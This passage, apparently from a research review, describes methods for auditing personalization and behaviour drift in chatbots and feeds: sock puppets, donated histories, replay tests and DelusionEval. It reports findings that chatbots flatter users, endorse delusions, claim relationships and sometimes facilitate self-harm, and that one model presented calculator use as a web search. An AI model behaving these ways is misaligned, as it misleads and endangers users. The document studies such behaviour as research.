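These totals show some of the gaps in a volunteer sample. Practical guidance made up only 8.4% of requests in ShareChat, though part of the difference from the totals arises because ShareChat averages five platforms and used a different classifier. InVivoGPT's donors were 61% men, which also looks high compared with the last row, but that row counts messages, not people.

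The totals can also show whether InVivoGPT's donors changed in the same way as other users. OpenAI's figures show a large fall in the share of technical requests, so the decline in programming use of ChatGPT was probably not limited to the 300 donors. Some programmers may have moved to Codex, which the totals exclude.

Researchers can make the comparison more exact by using the classification instructions that OpenAI publishes with the data. They should take the figures for both dates from the same release. PPC Land's *ChatGPT usage reaches 700 million users as personal applications dominate platform growth* reports that OpenAI's 2025 usage study put the share of messages unrelated to work at 53% in June 2024. In the newer data, the share works out to 48% for July. The gap is more likely to come from a difference in how OpenAI drew or sorted the samples than from a real fall of 5 points in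 one month.

According to Rijo, OpenAI's totals also leave out people who deleted their accounts or did not let it train models on their chats. These may include the users who were unhappiest with a change and those most concerned about privacy, whom donation studies also tend to miss. OpenAI describes the statistics as aggregates that are not meant to track individuals, so they cannot show whether a trend comes from new users or from existing users changing their habits. The most important limit for studying drift is that the published topics cover only what people asked, so a sample could match every row of the table and still contain unusually flattering replies.

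### Whom the invented users represent

Sock-puppet audits avoid the problem of users declining to take part, but researchers choose the personas, and the mix may not match the chatbot's real users. Suppose a chatbot flatters lonely users in 40% of replies and others in 10%. If half the personas are lonely, the audit will find an average of 25%. If only a tenth of real users are lonely, the true average is 13%. Eight of the nine personas in Juneja and Lomidze's audit of Replika had a mental health condition, so its rate of harmful replies applies to those personas, not to Replika's users as a whole.

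The personas' habits matter as much as their traits. *Auditing the audits* tested this on a simulated Twitter, using records from volunteers who had let a browser add-on collect what they saw and liked. The simulation compared a feed ranked by predicted likes and retweets with one that put the newest posts first. When invented users followed only 10 to 100 accounts, the typical post in the ranked feed was 1.7 times as old as in the newest-first feed. When users followed a realistic number of accounts, it was almost six times as old. An audit whose personas followed too few accounts would have badly underestimated how much the ranking favored older posts.

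Short sessions caused a different error. In audit sessions limited to the top 10 posts, ranking seemed to reduce the variety of authors by 40%, compared with 30% in sessions of realistic length. The simulation used its own ranking system, so these figures do not describe Twitter. But a chatbot audit involves similar choices about how often a persona writes, how long its sessions last and how much it reveals.

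The simulation also showed that an average over all users can hide differences between them. Ranking increased the visibility of far-right French politicians by about 70% overall. But when the researchers separated users by their politics, they found that ranking mainly favored politicians close to each user's own views. Auditors of chatbots should likewise report results for each persona before averaging them. To average across all users, they also need to know how common each kind of user is. They would have to learn that from surveys, company totals or donated chats, which bring selection bias.

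## What audits of YouTube and TikTok showed

Before chatbots had memory, researchers used fake accounts and real people's records to study how video platforms choose what each person sees. On YouTube, the two kinds of evidence seemed to conflict on whether recommendations lead people to extreme political videos. This conflict produced several methods that chatbot researchers can borrow, and some that work only for a feed.

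### The dispute over YouTube

Early concern came largely from stories of people who had moved from ordinary videos to far-right ones. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019) looked for this pattern among people who commented on three groups of channels, the most extreme being the "alt-right". Many commenters moved from milder channels to more extreme ones, but their comments cannot show whether they found the videos through recommendations or on their own.

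Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues ran 100,000 sock puppets to isolate YouTube's recommendations (*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, 2023). Each account played 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political categories, from very left to very right. The researchers then recorded the account's homepage and had the account follow YouTube's "up next" suggestions for 20 videos.

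The first homepage suggestion matched the account's politics 58% of the time for very-left accounts and 65.5% for very-right ones. As the very-right accounts followed the suggestions, the share of very-right videos rose by 37%, but those videos hardly became more extreme, with their average score going from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is furthest right.

Haroon and colleagues also counted suggestions from channels that earlier research had listed as conspiratorial, radical or otherwise problematic. These rose from 1.2% of suggestions at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of accounts received at least one. The share of accounts is much higher than the share of suggestions because each account received many suggestions. If each suggestion had a 2% chance of coming from such a channel, about a third of accounts would receive one within 20 suggestions.

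*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used real viewing records instead. The research company Nielsen had recorded the desktop browsing of a panel of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Far-right videos made up 0.17% of viewing time in 2016 and 0.30% in 2019. Videos did not become more extreme during a sitting, and people who watched far-right videos also visited far-right sites elsewhere. The researchers concluded that viewing mostly reflected what people were already looking for.

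Both results can be true because the methods measure different things. The sock puppets show what YouTube offers an account that accepts every suggestion, while the viewing records show what people watched after accepting some suggestions, ignoring others and searching for themselves. If a viewer always skips the 2% of suggestions that come from problematic channels, a sock-puppet audit will detect those suggestions, but her viewing record will contain none of those videos.

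The studies also defined extreme content differently. Haroon and colleagues used a list that included the "Intellectual Dark Web" and channels opposed to "social justice warriors". Hosseinmardi and colleagues put these in a separate "anti-woke" category, whose share of viewing time rose from 0.31% to 1.02%. A reader who considers those channels extreme could conclude from the same records that extreme viewing was growing quickly, but not that recommendations caused the growth.

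### Counterfactual bots

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment to estimate how a particular person's viewing would have differed if she had left the choice of videos to YouTube. The two studies above don't show this.

They began with the browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022 and extracted stretches of 120 videos that one person had watched in a row. They chose 125 of these histories, 93 of them from a group that mostly watched far-right news. Only about 1% of all the histories belonged to that group, so a random sample would have contained too few. For each history, they ran four logged-in accounts:

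| Account | First 60 videos | Next 60 videos |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The person's own | The person's own |
| "Up next" | The person's own | The top suggestion beside each video |
| Random sidebar | The person's own | A random choice from the top 30 suggestions beside each video |
| Random homepage | The person's own | A random choice from the top 15 homepage suggestions |

After the first 60 videos, YouTube had the same information about all four accounts. The researchers scored each later video for partisanship based on its channel, and subtracted the scores of each rule-following account from those of the control. A positive difference means the person's videos were more partisan than those of the account that left the choice to YouTube. Because identical accounts do not get identical suggestions, the researchers repeated the experiment an average of 2.6 times per history.

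The difference was positive under all three rules. It was small for people who watched centrist news and larger for those with more far-right news in their history. On average, following the recommendations led to less partisan viewing than the person's own path did.

This result is compatible with the increase that Haroon and colleagues found. They compared later suggestions with earlier ones, while the counterfactual bot study compared suggestions with what a real person watched next. Suggestions can become slightly more partisan over time and still be milder than a far-right viewer's own choices.

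The researchers call the difference the user's "preference", but it is not a pure measure of preference because the real person saw recommendations too, and YouTube had probably suggested some of her next 60 videos. The experiment also takes her first 60 videos as given, so it cannot show whether years of earlier recommendations had helped form her tastes.

In another experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right suggestions nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos of the switch, whether the history contained 30 videos or 120. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially after the longer history. An auditor who recorded only the sidebar would have missed the effect of history length.

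### When the design decides the result

Audits with invented accounts have also contradicted each other. Haroon and colleagues concluded that YouTube's recommendations leaned right, while Ibrahim and colleagues concluded in 2023 that they leaned left. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (2024), Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand noted that the two teams had chosen their starting videos differently, watched for different lengths of time and used different methods to preserve each account's history.

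To find out how much such choices matter, they ran sets of accounts that differed in only one respect and kept the accounts' actions within seconds of each other. They also compared accounts with identical settings to measure noise. Each account watched 32 videos, either popular or obscure, then watched a starting video and followed suggestions from it for ten steps.

Changing only the starting video shifted the suggested videos' average view count by 1.5 million or 2.9 million, depending on what the account had watched before. Changing all 32 earlier videos shifted it by 0.8 million or 1.8 million. These ranges overlap, but on average the most recent video had a larger effect than the 32 before it.

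The number of steps mattered even more. Suggested videos averaged 13.7 million views at the first step and 6.0 million at the tenth. A team could therefore report that YouTube favors popular videos or that it leads people to obscure ones, depending on how many steps the team followed.

Several shortcuts made no significant difference, including playing only part of each video and using browser cookies instead of logged-in accounts. Chandio and colleagues recommend these to save money, but some of the evidence is weak because they had only four sets of suggestions for each setting. When they compared watching half of each video with watching a quarter, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −3.5 million to +1.5 million views, so the effect could be larger than that of changing the starting video.

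### TikTok findings that did not last

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat two sock-puppet audits of TikTok's main feed, mainly one by Boeker and Urman from more than three years earlier. The attempt took about nine person-months.

The original studies caused part of the trouble. One team's code was no longer accessible and the other's was incomplete. The papers did not always state how long the accounts had watched each video, and their descriptions did not always match the code. In one audit, the accounts had simulated an interest in a sports event that was long over.

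TikTok had also changed. About one in 20 items was now a livestream and one in four was an advertisement, so the old programs no longer worked. The website's layout changed several more times during the new study. TikTok banned five accounts near the end of the audit and 15 more afterward, and in Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers gave up there.

When they finally had results, several differed from the earlier ones:

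| Question | Earlier audits | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which action affected the feed most? | Following a creator | Watching a video |
| Did watching beyond 75% of a video add much? | No | Yes, when the account watched it four times over |
| How similar were the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically? | 35% | 10% |

The new audit shows that these findings did not hold in early 2025, but it doesn't show when or why they stopped holding. TikTok may have changed its algorithm, or different videos may have been available. Some of the earlier results may also have been wrong from the start, because in one setup the accounts spent less time on videos that matched their interests than on other videos.

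Audit results also depended on how similarity was measured. Mosnar and colleagues compared the hashtags seen by American accounts with those seen by accounts in other countries. Under a strict measure of overlap, the similarity between most foreign feeds and the American feeds was about a tenth of the similarity among the American feeds. When one shared hashtag was enough for a match, the similarity was about 65% across countries, compared with 80–90% among the American accounts.

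After the audit, the researchers requested the accounts' data from TikTok under the GDPR. The viewing histories were almost complete, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website. TikTok had apparently not recorded the bots' likes and follows, so the finding that watching mattered more than following may apply only to the website.

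### What donated TikTok histories added

*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2024) covers 9.2 million video views between July 2020 and February 2022, taken from viewing histories donated by 347 people. Their average daily viewing time rose from 29 minutes on the first day of use to more than 50 minutes by the 120th. The share of videos they watched to the end stayed at about 45%.

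A steady completion rate suggests that TikTok did not get better at finding videos that people would finish, even as they spent more time there. But the study included only people who were still using TikTok, and including those who had lost interest and quit might have lowered the average. Only 26% of the donors had 120 days of data, but the results for this group alone were similar, so a change in the mix of donors does not explain the increase in time spent.

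None of the 347 donated histories contained any likes for one two-month period, probably because TikTok had failed to record them. If a kind of record disappears from every donated history on the same date, researchers should suspect a problem with the export before concluding that people changed their behavior.

Payment caused other problems. Donors could earn up to $20, and the researchers caught 31 duplicate or nearly duplicate donations under different email addresses. Although the advertisements targeted people in the United States, 52% of the donors were in Africa. To check for invented histories, the researchers looked up the videos in each file and found at least 70% of them on TikTok.

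### AI agents and cloned accounts

Two audits published in 2026 were designed to keep the control of scripted accounts while making the comparisons more informative. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* describes 1,120 accounts that browsed the social network X for 24 days around the 2024 US presidential election. GPT-4o read each post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. It played 14 personas with 80 accounts each. GPT-4o had the same instructions for every account in a persona, but some accounts showed X a different age, gender or location.

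Every account used both X's algorithmic feed and its chronological feed of posts from followed accounts. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed and about 5.4% of the algorithmic feed, a 39% increase. The increase was 80% for left-leaning personas, but there was no clear difference for right-leaning personas. GPT-4o's own tendencies may have influenced these figures, because X selected posts partly in response to its choices.

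Changing the visible age, gender or location had almost no effect on average. But when the researchers looked at each persona separately, 26 of 252 effects were statistically significant, about twice as many as expected by chance. Some went in opposite directions and canceled out in the average. With only 20 accounts per combination, the study cannot reliably show which effects are real, but its joint tests indicate that X's response varied between personas.

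Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, found a way to copy a TikTok account's history. They recorded the data that the mobile app sent to TikTok about what an account had watched, then sent equivalent data from new accounts. To test this, they requested the next 200 videos for an account that had watched cooking videos, four clones of it and three accounts with no history. The clones' feeds contained about as many cooking videos as the original's, and far more than the feeds of the accounts with no history.

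The team could then treat accounts with the same history in different ways. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching them, 16% for clones that skipped them, and 4.75% for clones that marked them "Not Interested". TikTok puts that option in a menu that many users may never open.

The effect did not always last. In 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, some accounts rejected a topic for 200 videos and then started watching it again. The topic returned in 11 runs after skipping and in 5 after "Not Interested". A real person might have replaced the old interest with a new one, which the accounts never did, so these counts may not match what users experience.

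TikTok also adapted quickly to new accounts. *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026) found that most of the rapid increase in videos matching an account's interests came within the first 200 videos. An audit would have to start measuring early to detect this change, as with chatbots' political pandering.

### What carries over to chatbots

Chatbots that offer temporary chats without personalization allow a comparison much like the one between X's two feeds. A researcher can send a probe in a temporary chat and then in an ordinary one, from the same account on the same day. The difference between the replies is an estimate of the stored history's effect. This would complement a fresh-account control, since two chats from one account are more likely to use the same version of the chatbot. But the company could give the temporary chat a different system prompt.

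Researchers can also copy the check that Kaplan and colleagues made before applying any treatment. If two chatbot accounts are supposed to have equivalent histories, their replies to the same probes should be about as similar as repeated replies from one account. Without this check, a difference that existed before the treatment would look like an effect of it.

The missing likes on TikTok suggest that researchers should also download each account's data at the end of a persona audit and confirm that the company recorded the messages, ratings and settings they thought they had entered.

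Recent activity may matter more than older history in a chatbot too. To test this, a team could give two groups of accounts the same sessions in different orders, so that the nurse from the earlier example discusses her bakery either just before the probe or weeks earlier. The YouTube results also suggest probing in more than one place, because a topic may lose its influence within a conversation after a few messages but remain in the chatbot's memory for months.

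Findings about chatbots may become outdated faster than those about TikTok, since the API version of GPT-5 reversed its behavior within two months. Researchers should therefore publish their scripts, settings and dates when a study ends.

Other parts of these methods depend on a feed choosing from existing items. Researchers can label a YouTube channel once and use that label for every account that receives one of its videos. A chatbot writes a new reply each time, so someone has to score every reply, which introduces errors. Donated conversations are also harder to check than TikTok histories, which contain links to existing videos. A donated conversation has no public copy, and a language model could easily write a fake one.

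The biggest difference from chatbot audits is that a control account on YouTube can play a real person's 61st video whatever the site has just suggested. A person's 61st message to a chatbot may not fit a new 60th reply, which is also a problem with fixed scripts. If researchers rewrite the message to fit, they are no longer copying the person.

For the same reason, researchers cannot clone a chatbot account by sending its old messages again. The new account would get different replies and might store different facts. A replay test avoids this by supplying the recorded replies along with the messages, but it tests a model, not the account. In the app, researchers have to run longer conversations many times and compare groups of results.

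## Direct comparisons of invented and real histories

Researchers who run scripted audits assume that a chatbot treats an invented user's history much like a real one. They can test this by asking the same questions in real users' accounts and on behalf of invented users. They can also put a real person's recorded conversations into a model's context and see how its next reply changes.

### The same questions in 800 real accounts

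In the crowdsourced audit by Wang and colleagues, 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States pasted 13 questions into their own accounts and copied the replies into a survey. Nine questions asked for five recommendations each, such as movies, restaurants or companies the person might like. The other four came from benchmarks and covered college medicine (two questions) and whether an action was ethical (two questions).

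The researchers also sent the questions repeatedly through the API to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of these calls contained only the question. Others began with information about an invented user, in one of three forms:

| Invented user | What the model received before the question |
|---|---|
| Random history | A WildChat conversation with more than four turns, chosen at random |
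| Relevant history | A WildChat conversation on a topic close to the question |
| Profile | A short description of a person |

These invented users had no accounts and existed only as text placed before the question, so the study tests the effect of a persona's content but not how a chatbot's own memory would store it.

Given only the question, the API recommended Tesla in 93% of replies and the clothing company Patagonia in 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in real users' accounts. Replies in real users' accounts were more varied than the API's on all nine recommendation questions.

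Both kinds of WildChat history produced less variety in replies than real accounts did, while profiles generally produced more. A likely reason is that a profile gives the model personal details every time, while a real account may hold few details or none relevant to the question. Each profile also combined a randomly chosen description with five sentences from another source, so it could describe a working mayor who was also retired. An auditor using WildChat histories would therefore have underestimated how much replies differ between users, and one using profiles would have overestimated it.

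On the medical questions, the profiles still fell a little short of matching real users' accounts. The real accounts produced all four possible answers to one question. Only the profiles covered a similar range, but they produced the right answer more often than the real accounts did.

The gap between 93% and 35% does not measure the effect of memory alone, because the app also adds a system prompt and may know roughly where the user is. A second reply from a temporary chat would have helped separate these causes. The survey also told ChatGPT users to make sure memory was on, so some replies may have come from accounts that normally ran without it.

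About half of the 1,606 people who started the survey did not finish, often because they did not want to log in to a chatbot account or found it slow. For three questions, ChatGPT users also supplied links to their chats, and the researchers checked 50 of these. Only 32 were usable, and 27 of those showed the right question in a new chat with the reply the participant had reported. Four contained earlier messages, against the instructions. That error rate is too low to explain a fall from 93% to 35%.

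### Whether the right users get the right answers

All three measures of variety that Wang and colleagues used would stay the same if the replies were shuffled among the users, so they can't show whether a persona gets the same kind of replies as the real user it matches. Suppose a vegetarian's chatbot recommends vegetarian restaurants and a steak lover's chatbot recommends steakhouses. An audit would find the same variety even if its vegetarian persona got the steakhouses and its steak-lover persona got the vegetarian restaurants.

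Matching the share of users who get each recommendation would not be enough either. Suppose 35% of both invented and real users were told about Tesla, but chance determined which invented users were. An invented user and the real person she represents would still get the same result in about 55% of pairs (0.35 × 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65). A researcher who saw that figure might think the personas worked fairly well.

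A better test would pair each persona with one real person. Wang and colleagues offered participants 40 cents to paste in their saved memories, which would be suitable material. Researchers could build a persona from each participant's memories, ask it the same questions, and check whether its answers are closer to those from that participant's account than to those from other participants' accounts. They would also need two replies to each question from the participant's account, since the persona's answers cannot be expected to match that account's replies more closely than those replies match each other.

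### How a replay test works

A replay test avoids the problem of inventing a realistic person, because it uses the real history. The usual procedure is:

1. Remove names and other identifying details from a donated history.
2. Pick one of the user's messages and cut off everything after it, including the chatbot's original reply.
3. Send what remains to a model through the API and save its next reply.
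4. Move on to the user's next message, with the original reply back in place before it. The new model's reply never becomes part of the history.
5. Have a judge model score the new and original replies with the same instructions.

If U is a user's message and A is an original reply, the model first receives U1, then U1 A1 U2, then U1 A1 U2 A2 U3. Each time, it responds to a message that a real person wrote in a real conversation.

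Researchers measure the effect of a history by changing what comes before the message. They could send the diver's July question about camera flashes once by itself and once after six months of her conversations. The model, date and question would be the same, so a difference larger than the usual noise would have to come from the earlier conversations.

### Histories from 38 students

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected new histories for this kind of test. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a study website running GPT-4.1 Mini for the questions they would normally ask a chatbot. The site kept everything in one long conversation, and the average participant sent 90 messages.

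The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o labeled the replies, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of the replies the annotators checked.

Each model answered the dilemmas with no context, with an invented context, with a participant's real history, and with a memory profile that a language model had condensed from that history. The invented contexts were machine-written conversations about facts and writing tasks. They were as long as the real histories but contained nothing about any user.

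| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with real history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full history it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest this was because the profile included an instruction to personalize the reply. If so, the wording of a company's memory instructions could matter more than what the chatbot remembers, and the company could change that wording at any time.

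The invented contexts raised sycophancy too, by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. For GPT-4.1 Mini, a real history had about the same effect. The mere presence of a long text in the context may therefore explain much of what looks like a chatbot adapting to someone it knows. This makes the control group with long but irrelevant histories especially useful in a persona audit.

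Llama produced nonsense after 38% of the real histories and 55% of the invented contexts, and its results exclude those cases. Only 38 people supplied histories, so the result for GPT-5.1 does not rule out a modest change. The changes in the table come from a regression with extra terms for gender and politics. As the equation is written, they describe only the 8 participants who were neither men nor liberal. The extra terms were not significant, so the averages for all 38 are probably similar.

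The study also tested whether a history moves replies toward its owner's views. Participants read pairs of short explanations of political topics, one written with their history and one without, and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each reflected their own views. On average, the history made no significant difference to the ratings for either model.

However, the ratings rose when a model had correctly worked out a participant's politics. A "very accurate" picture of the participant raised the rating by about 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with cases where the model could infer nothing. This is better evidence of personalization than a wide spread of answers, because participants judged whether the replies fitted them. It also means that auditors whose personas never reveal their politics could wrongly conclude that a chatbot does not adapt to political views.

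### DelusionEval

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed much more troubling conversations, taken from 18 of the people in the earlier log study of users who reported harm.

The researchers cut the histories into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages. For each of 16 chatbot behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest, they picked windows in which the original chatbot had shown the behavior often. GPT-5.1 then rated whether each window made sense without the rest of the conversation, and eight researchers read the candidates. This left 589 different windows, some used for more than one behavior.

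They replayed the windows with 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Alibaba, and GPT-5.1 scored the replies. The table groups the 16 behaviors into five categories:

| Share of replies showing the behavior | Original replies | GPT-4o, replayed | GPT-5.4, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional, such as claiming to be sentient | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Claiming a relationship with the user | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
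| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | About 21% |
| Facilitating self-harm or violence | 11.7% | 6.7% | Under 1% |
| Discouraging self-harm or violence | 25.0% | About 22% | 63.2% |

All the models scored lower than the original replies on the first four categories, but this is weak evidence that they are safer. GPT-4o itself scored far lower when replayed, although it had written at least 64% of the original replies. The way the researchers chose the windows partly explains this. Suppose a chatbot endorses a delusion in half its replies, roughly at random. If researchers keep only the conversations in which it happened to do so nearly every time, the same chatbot will endorse the delusion in closer to half its replies on a second run.

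Moore and colleagues expected some drop for this reason, but note that the original conversations may also have involved a different version of GPT-4o, a system prompt and memory. Their results cannot show how much each factor contributed. Choosing windows only by what the user wrote would remove the selection problem.

The replayed GPT-4o is therefore a fairer baseline for newer models. GPT-5.4 still did much better, with a delusional reply rate of 15.6% compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o. Progress was not steady, since the older GPT-4 Turbo had a rate of 32.3%. Donated histories alone could not have shown this, because people brought different problems to each model, whereas in the replay every model answered the same messages.

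Results also differed between companies' models. Grok 4.20 gave delusional replies about 70% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 64.1% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 discouraged self-harm in 47.4% of replies in the relevant windows, compared with 70.0% for GPT-5.4. The data came from only 18 people, who contributed between 3 and 99 windows each, but leaving out any one of them did not reverse the main comparisons between models.

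To test longer contexts, the researchers put more of the original conversation before each window. With 350 extra messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Because a longer history could contain more bad replies for the model to copy, the researchers also accounted for how often a behavior had already occurred. After this adjustment, 100 extra messages still raised relationship claims by about 6 points and delusional replies by about 4, but had no clear effect on sycophancy. The extra messages came from the same conversation, so these results apply to very long chats, not to memory between chats.

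### What a replay leaves out

In a replay, the recorded user cannot react to the new model. If GPT-5.4 urges the user to call a friend, the next message still answers whatever the original chatbot said. Replay can show that a model would have handled a given moment better, but not whether the conversation would have gone differently. This was less of a problem for the counterfactual bots on YouTube.

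The history also contains another model's replies, which can influence the new model. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write the early replies in a conversation and another write the last. They compared these conversations with ones the second model had written alone. On a test of following instructions, 18 of 72 pairings differed significantly, when about 4 would be expected by chance. The changes ranged from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 13. Switching between GPT-5 models made almost no difference on a test of questions about a text, but on the instruction test, GPT-5-nano did about 10 points better after replies by larger GPT-5 models.

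Models can also pick up working habits. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave a large Qwen model the history of a much smaller one during a series of shopping tasks. The large model then mentioned checking its work almost as rarely as the small one did. Replacing the history with a summary reduced this copying. These were agent tasks, but if chat works the same way, replaying full transcripts would carry over more of the old model's style than a product that stores only summaries would.

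OpenAI has been able to check how much this matters by comparing replays with what happens after a release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed recent ChatGPT conversations with newer models to predict how often 20 kinds of misbehavior would occur in real use. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. When the real rate changed by at least that much between models, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

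The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect replay would have reproduced the real rates, but the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the test setup and the real product. Without those differences, using the previous model's conversations would have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5.

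Outside researchers should run the same check by replaying some histories with the model that wrote them. They can do this only while that model is still available, and their setup will differ from the product more than OpenAI's does, in particular because the API does not include the product's memory. The results from Jain and colleagues show how much that could matter. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the estimated effect of knowing a user would be 12 points with the full history and 45 with a profile, and outsiders do not know which is closer to what Google's app gives the model.

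Replays have a clear advantage in realism over simulated users, whose messages can be implausibly tidy or continue long after a person would have stopped. According to OpenAI, when GPT-5.2 was asked to tell tests from real use, it labeled 5.1% of replayed conversations, 5.4% of real ones and nearly all standard tests as tests. Some models can tell that they did not write the earlier replies, but Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that models almost never mention this when simply asked to continue. Careless anonymization could undo the advantage in realism. DelusionEval's software sometimes replaced names with full names and professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat.

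### Rerunning the same histories every month

A team could use replay to track how a company changes its chatbot by sending the same donated histories and messages to the company's current model every month. Since these inputs would stay the same, a lasting change in the replies would have to come from the company or from the team's own equipment.

To rule out faults in the test setup, the team could replay the histories each month with an open-weight model stored on its own computers. That model cannot change, so if its scores shift, something is wrong with the software or the judge. The judge should also be a stored open-weight model, and the team should run each month's test twice to measure noise.

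Replaying the same messages each month makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the team replays one message from each of 1,000 donors, and flattery rises from 22% of replies in May to 25% in June. With different messages each month, the margin of error on that 3-point rise would be about 3.7 points, so the rise could be due to chance. With the same messages, only the replies that changed matter. If 8% became flattering and 5% stopped being so, the margin is about 2.2 points, and the rise is statistically significant.

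The cost is manageable. One run of DelusionEval cost between $34 and $228 per model, including the judge, and produced several thousand replies.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes a similar comparison at OpenAI. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five successive OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, and used the same judge for every model. For each kind of misbehavior, they ranked the models by how often it occurred in the replays and in real use. The two rankings tended to agree, with an average correlation of 0.57. This is encouraging for outside researchers because WildChat is public, but Sheahan and Carroll ran the models through OpenAI's full safety system, which an outside team cannot do.

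When another OpenAI model replaced the judge in a separate comparison of 15 models from four companies, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. A monthly series would still need the same judge throughout, because a new one can shift all the rates without changing the order of the models.

Their tests were timed to model releases, but behavior can also change between releases. Williams and colleagues found that, in real ChatGPT traffic, the typical rate of misbehavior varied more during one model's time in use than from that model to the next. They could not tell how much of this variation came from new system prompts and other adjustments by OpenAI, and how much from changes in what people asked. Monthly replays would help because they keep the users' messages the same. If misbehavior rose in donated conversations but not in the replays, either the users had changed or OpenAI had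 changed something outside the model. Sending probes from new accounts in the app would help show which.

A fixed set of histories slowly goes out of date. WildChat's conversations are from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of those that Sheahan and Carroll used had at most two user messages. The replays were much worse at predicting misbehavior linked to tools and longer tasks, which people now give chatbots more often. Short conversations also provide little evidence of how a model treats someone who has used it for months. A monitoring team would do better with long donated histories and should add new ones every year or so. If it replays the old and new sets side by side for a few months, it can measure how much of any jump in the results comes from the new conversations and adjust the series.

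## Consent, privacy and legal limits

A team that replays donated histories every month may still be sending a donor's messages to a model years after she uploaded them. She probably could not recall most of those messages even when she agreed to donate them.

### What donors agree to

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, by Tran, Lu and colleagues, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Although 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% had discussed their finances. Each participant also judged 30 hypothetical cases in which someone shared their conversations. Participants found the sharing more acceptable when they had consented, when the chats were anonymous or when personal details had been removed. Neither the recipient (a university or an insurance company) nor the purpose (research or advertising)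 made a detectable difference. Researchers therefore should not expect people to accept weaker protections because their data will be used for research.

Consent is supposed to be informed, but few donors can know what is in their files. The 300 people in InVivoGPT donated an average of about 2,750 turns each. At ten seconds per turn, a donor would need more than seven hours to read them all, and the study paid $5 for the conversations. Before the upload, a program on the donor's computer could sort her chats by topic and list those about health, sex, money or other people, so that she could remove a whole topic at once. If the program also counted the removed chats by month, without saving their content, researchers could estimate the bias caused by the removals.

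Moore and colleagues accepted chat histories from family members as well as from users. One participant died while messaging with the chatbot, so someone else must have supplied that history. A family may have good reasons to share it, but can only guess what the user would have wanted.

Many people can still be identified after their names are removed. Suppose the nurse from the persona audit were real and lived in a city of 500,000, where 1 in 100 people is a nurse, 1 in 60 is 41 years old and 1 in 1,000 plans to open a bakery. If these traits are unrelated, the expected number of people with all three is about 0.08, so a person who has them is probably the only one. Every month of chats adds more such details. Researchers studying context accumulation can't remove them all, because they need to know what information the chatbot had about the user.

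Restricting who can read the histories is safer. Moore and colleagues removed identifiers before their analysis and still withheld the full logs. According to Tran and colleagues, ShareGPT, an open collection of ChatGPT conversations, was withdrawn because it contained social security numbers and other identifying information.

Donors should also know which companies will receive their chats. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, for example, used Google's Gemini to rate people's health conversations with ChatGPT. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that an organization must inform people before it passes on their data, even if the recipient could not identify them. On that reasoning, a European team would have to use its consent form to name the company whose model rates the chats. A team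 that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids the transfer.

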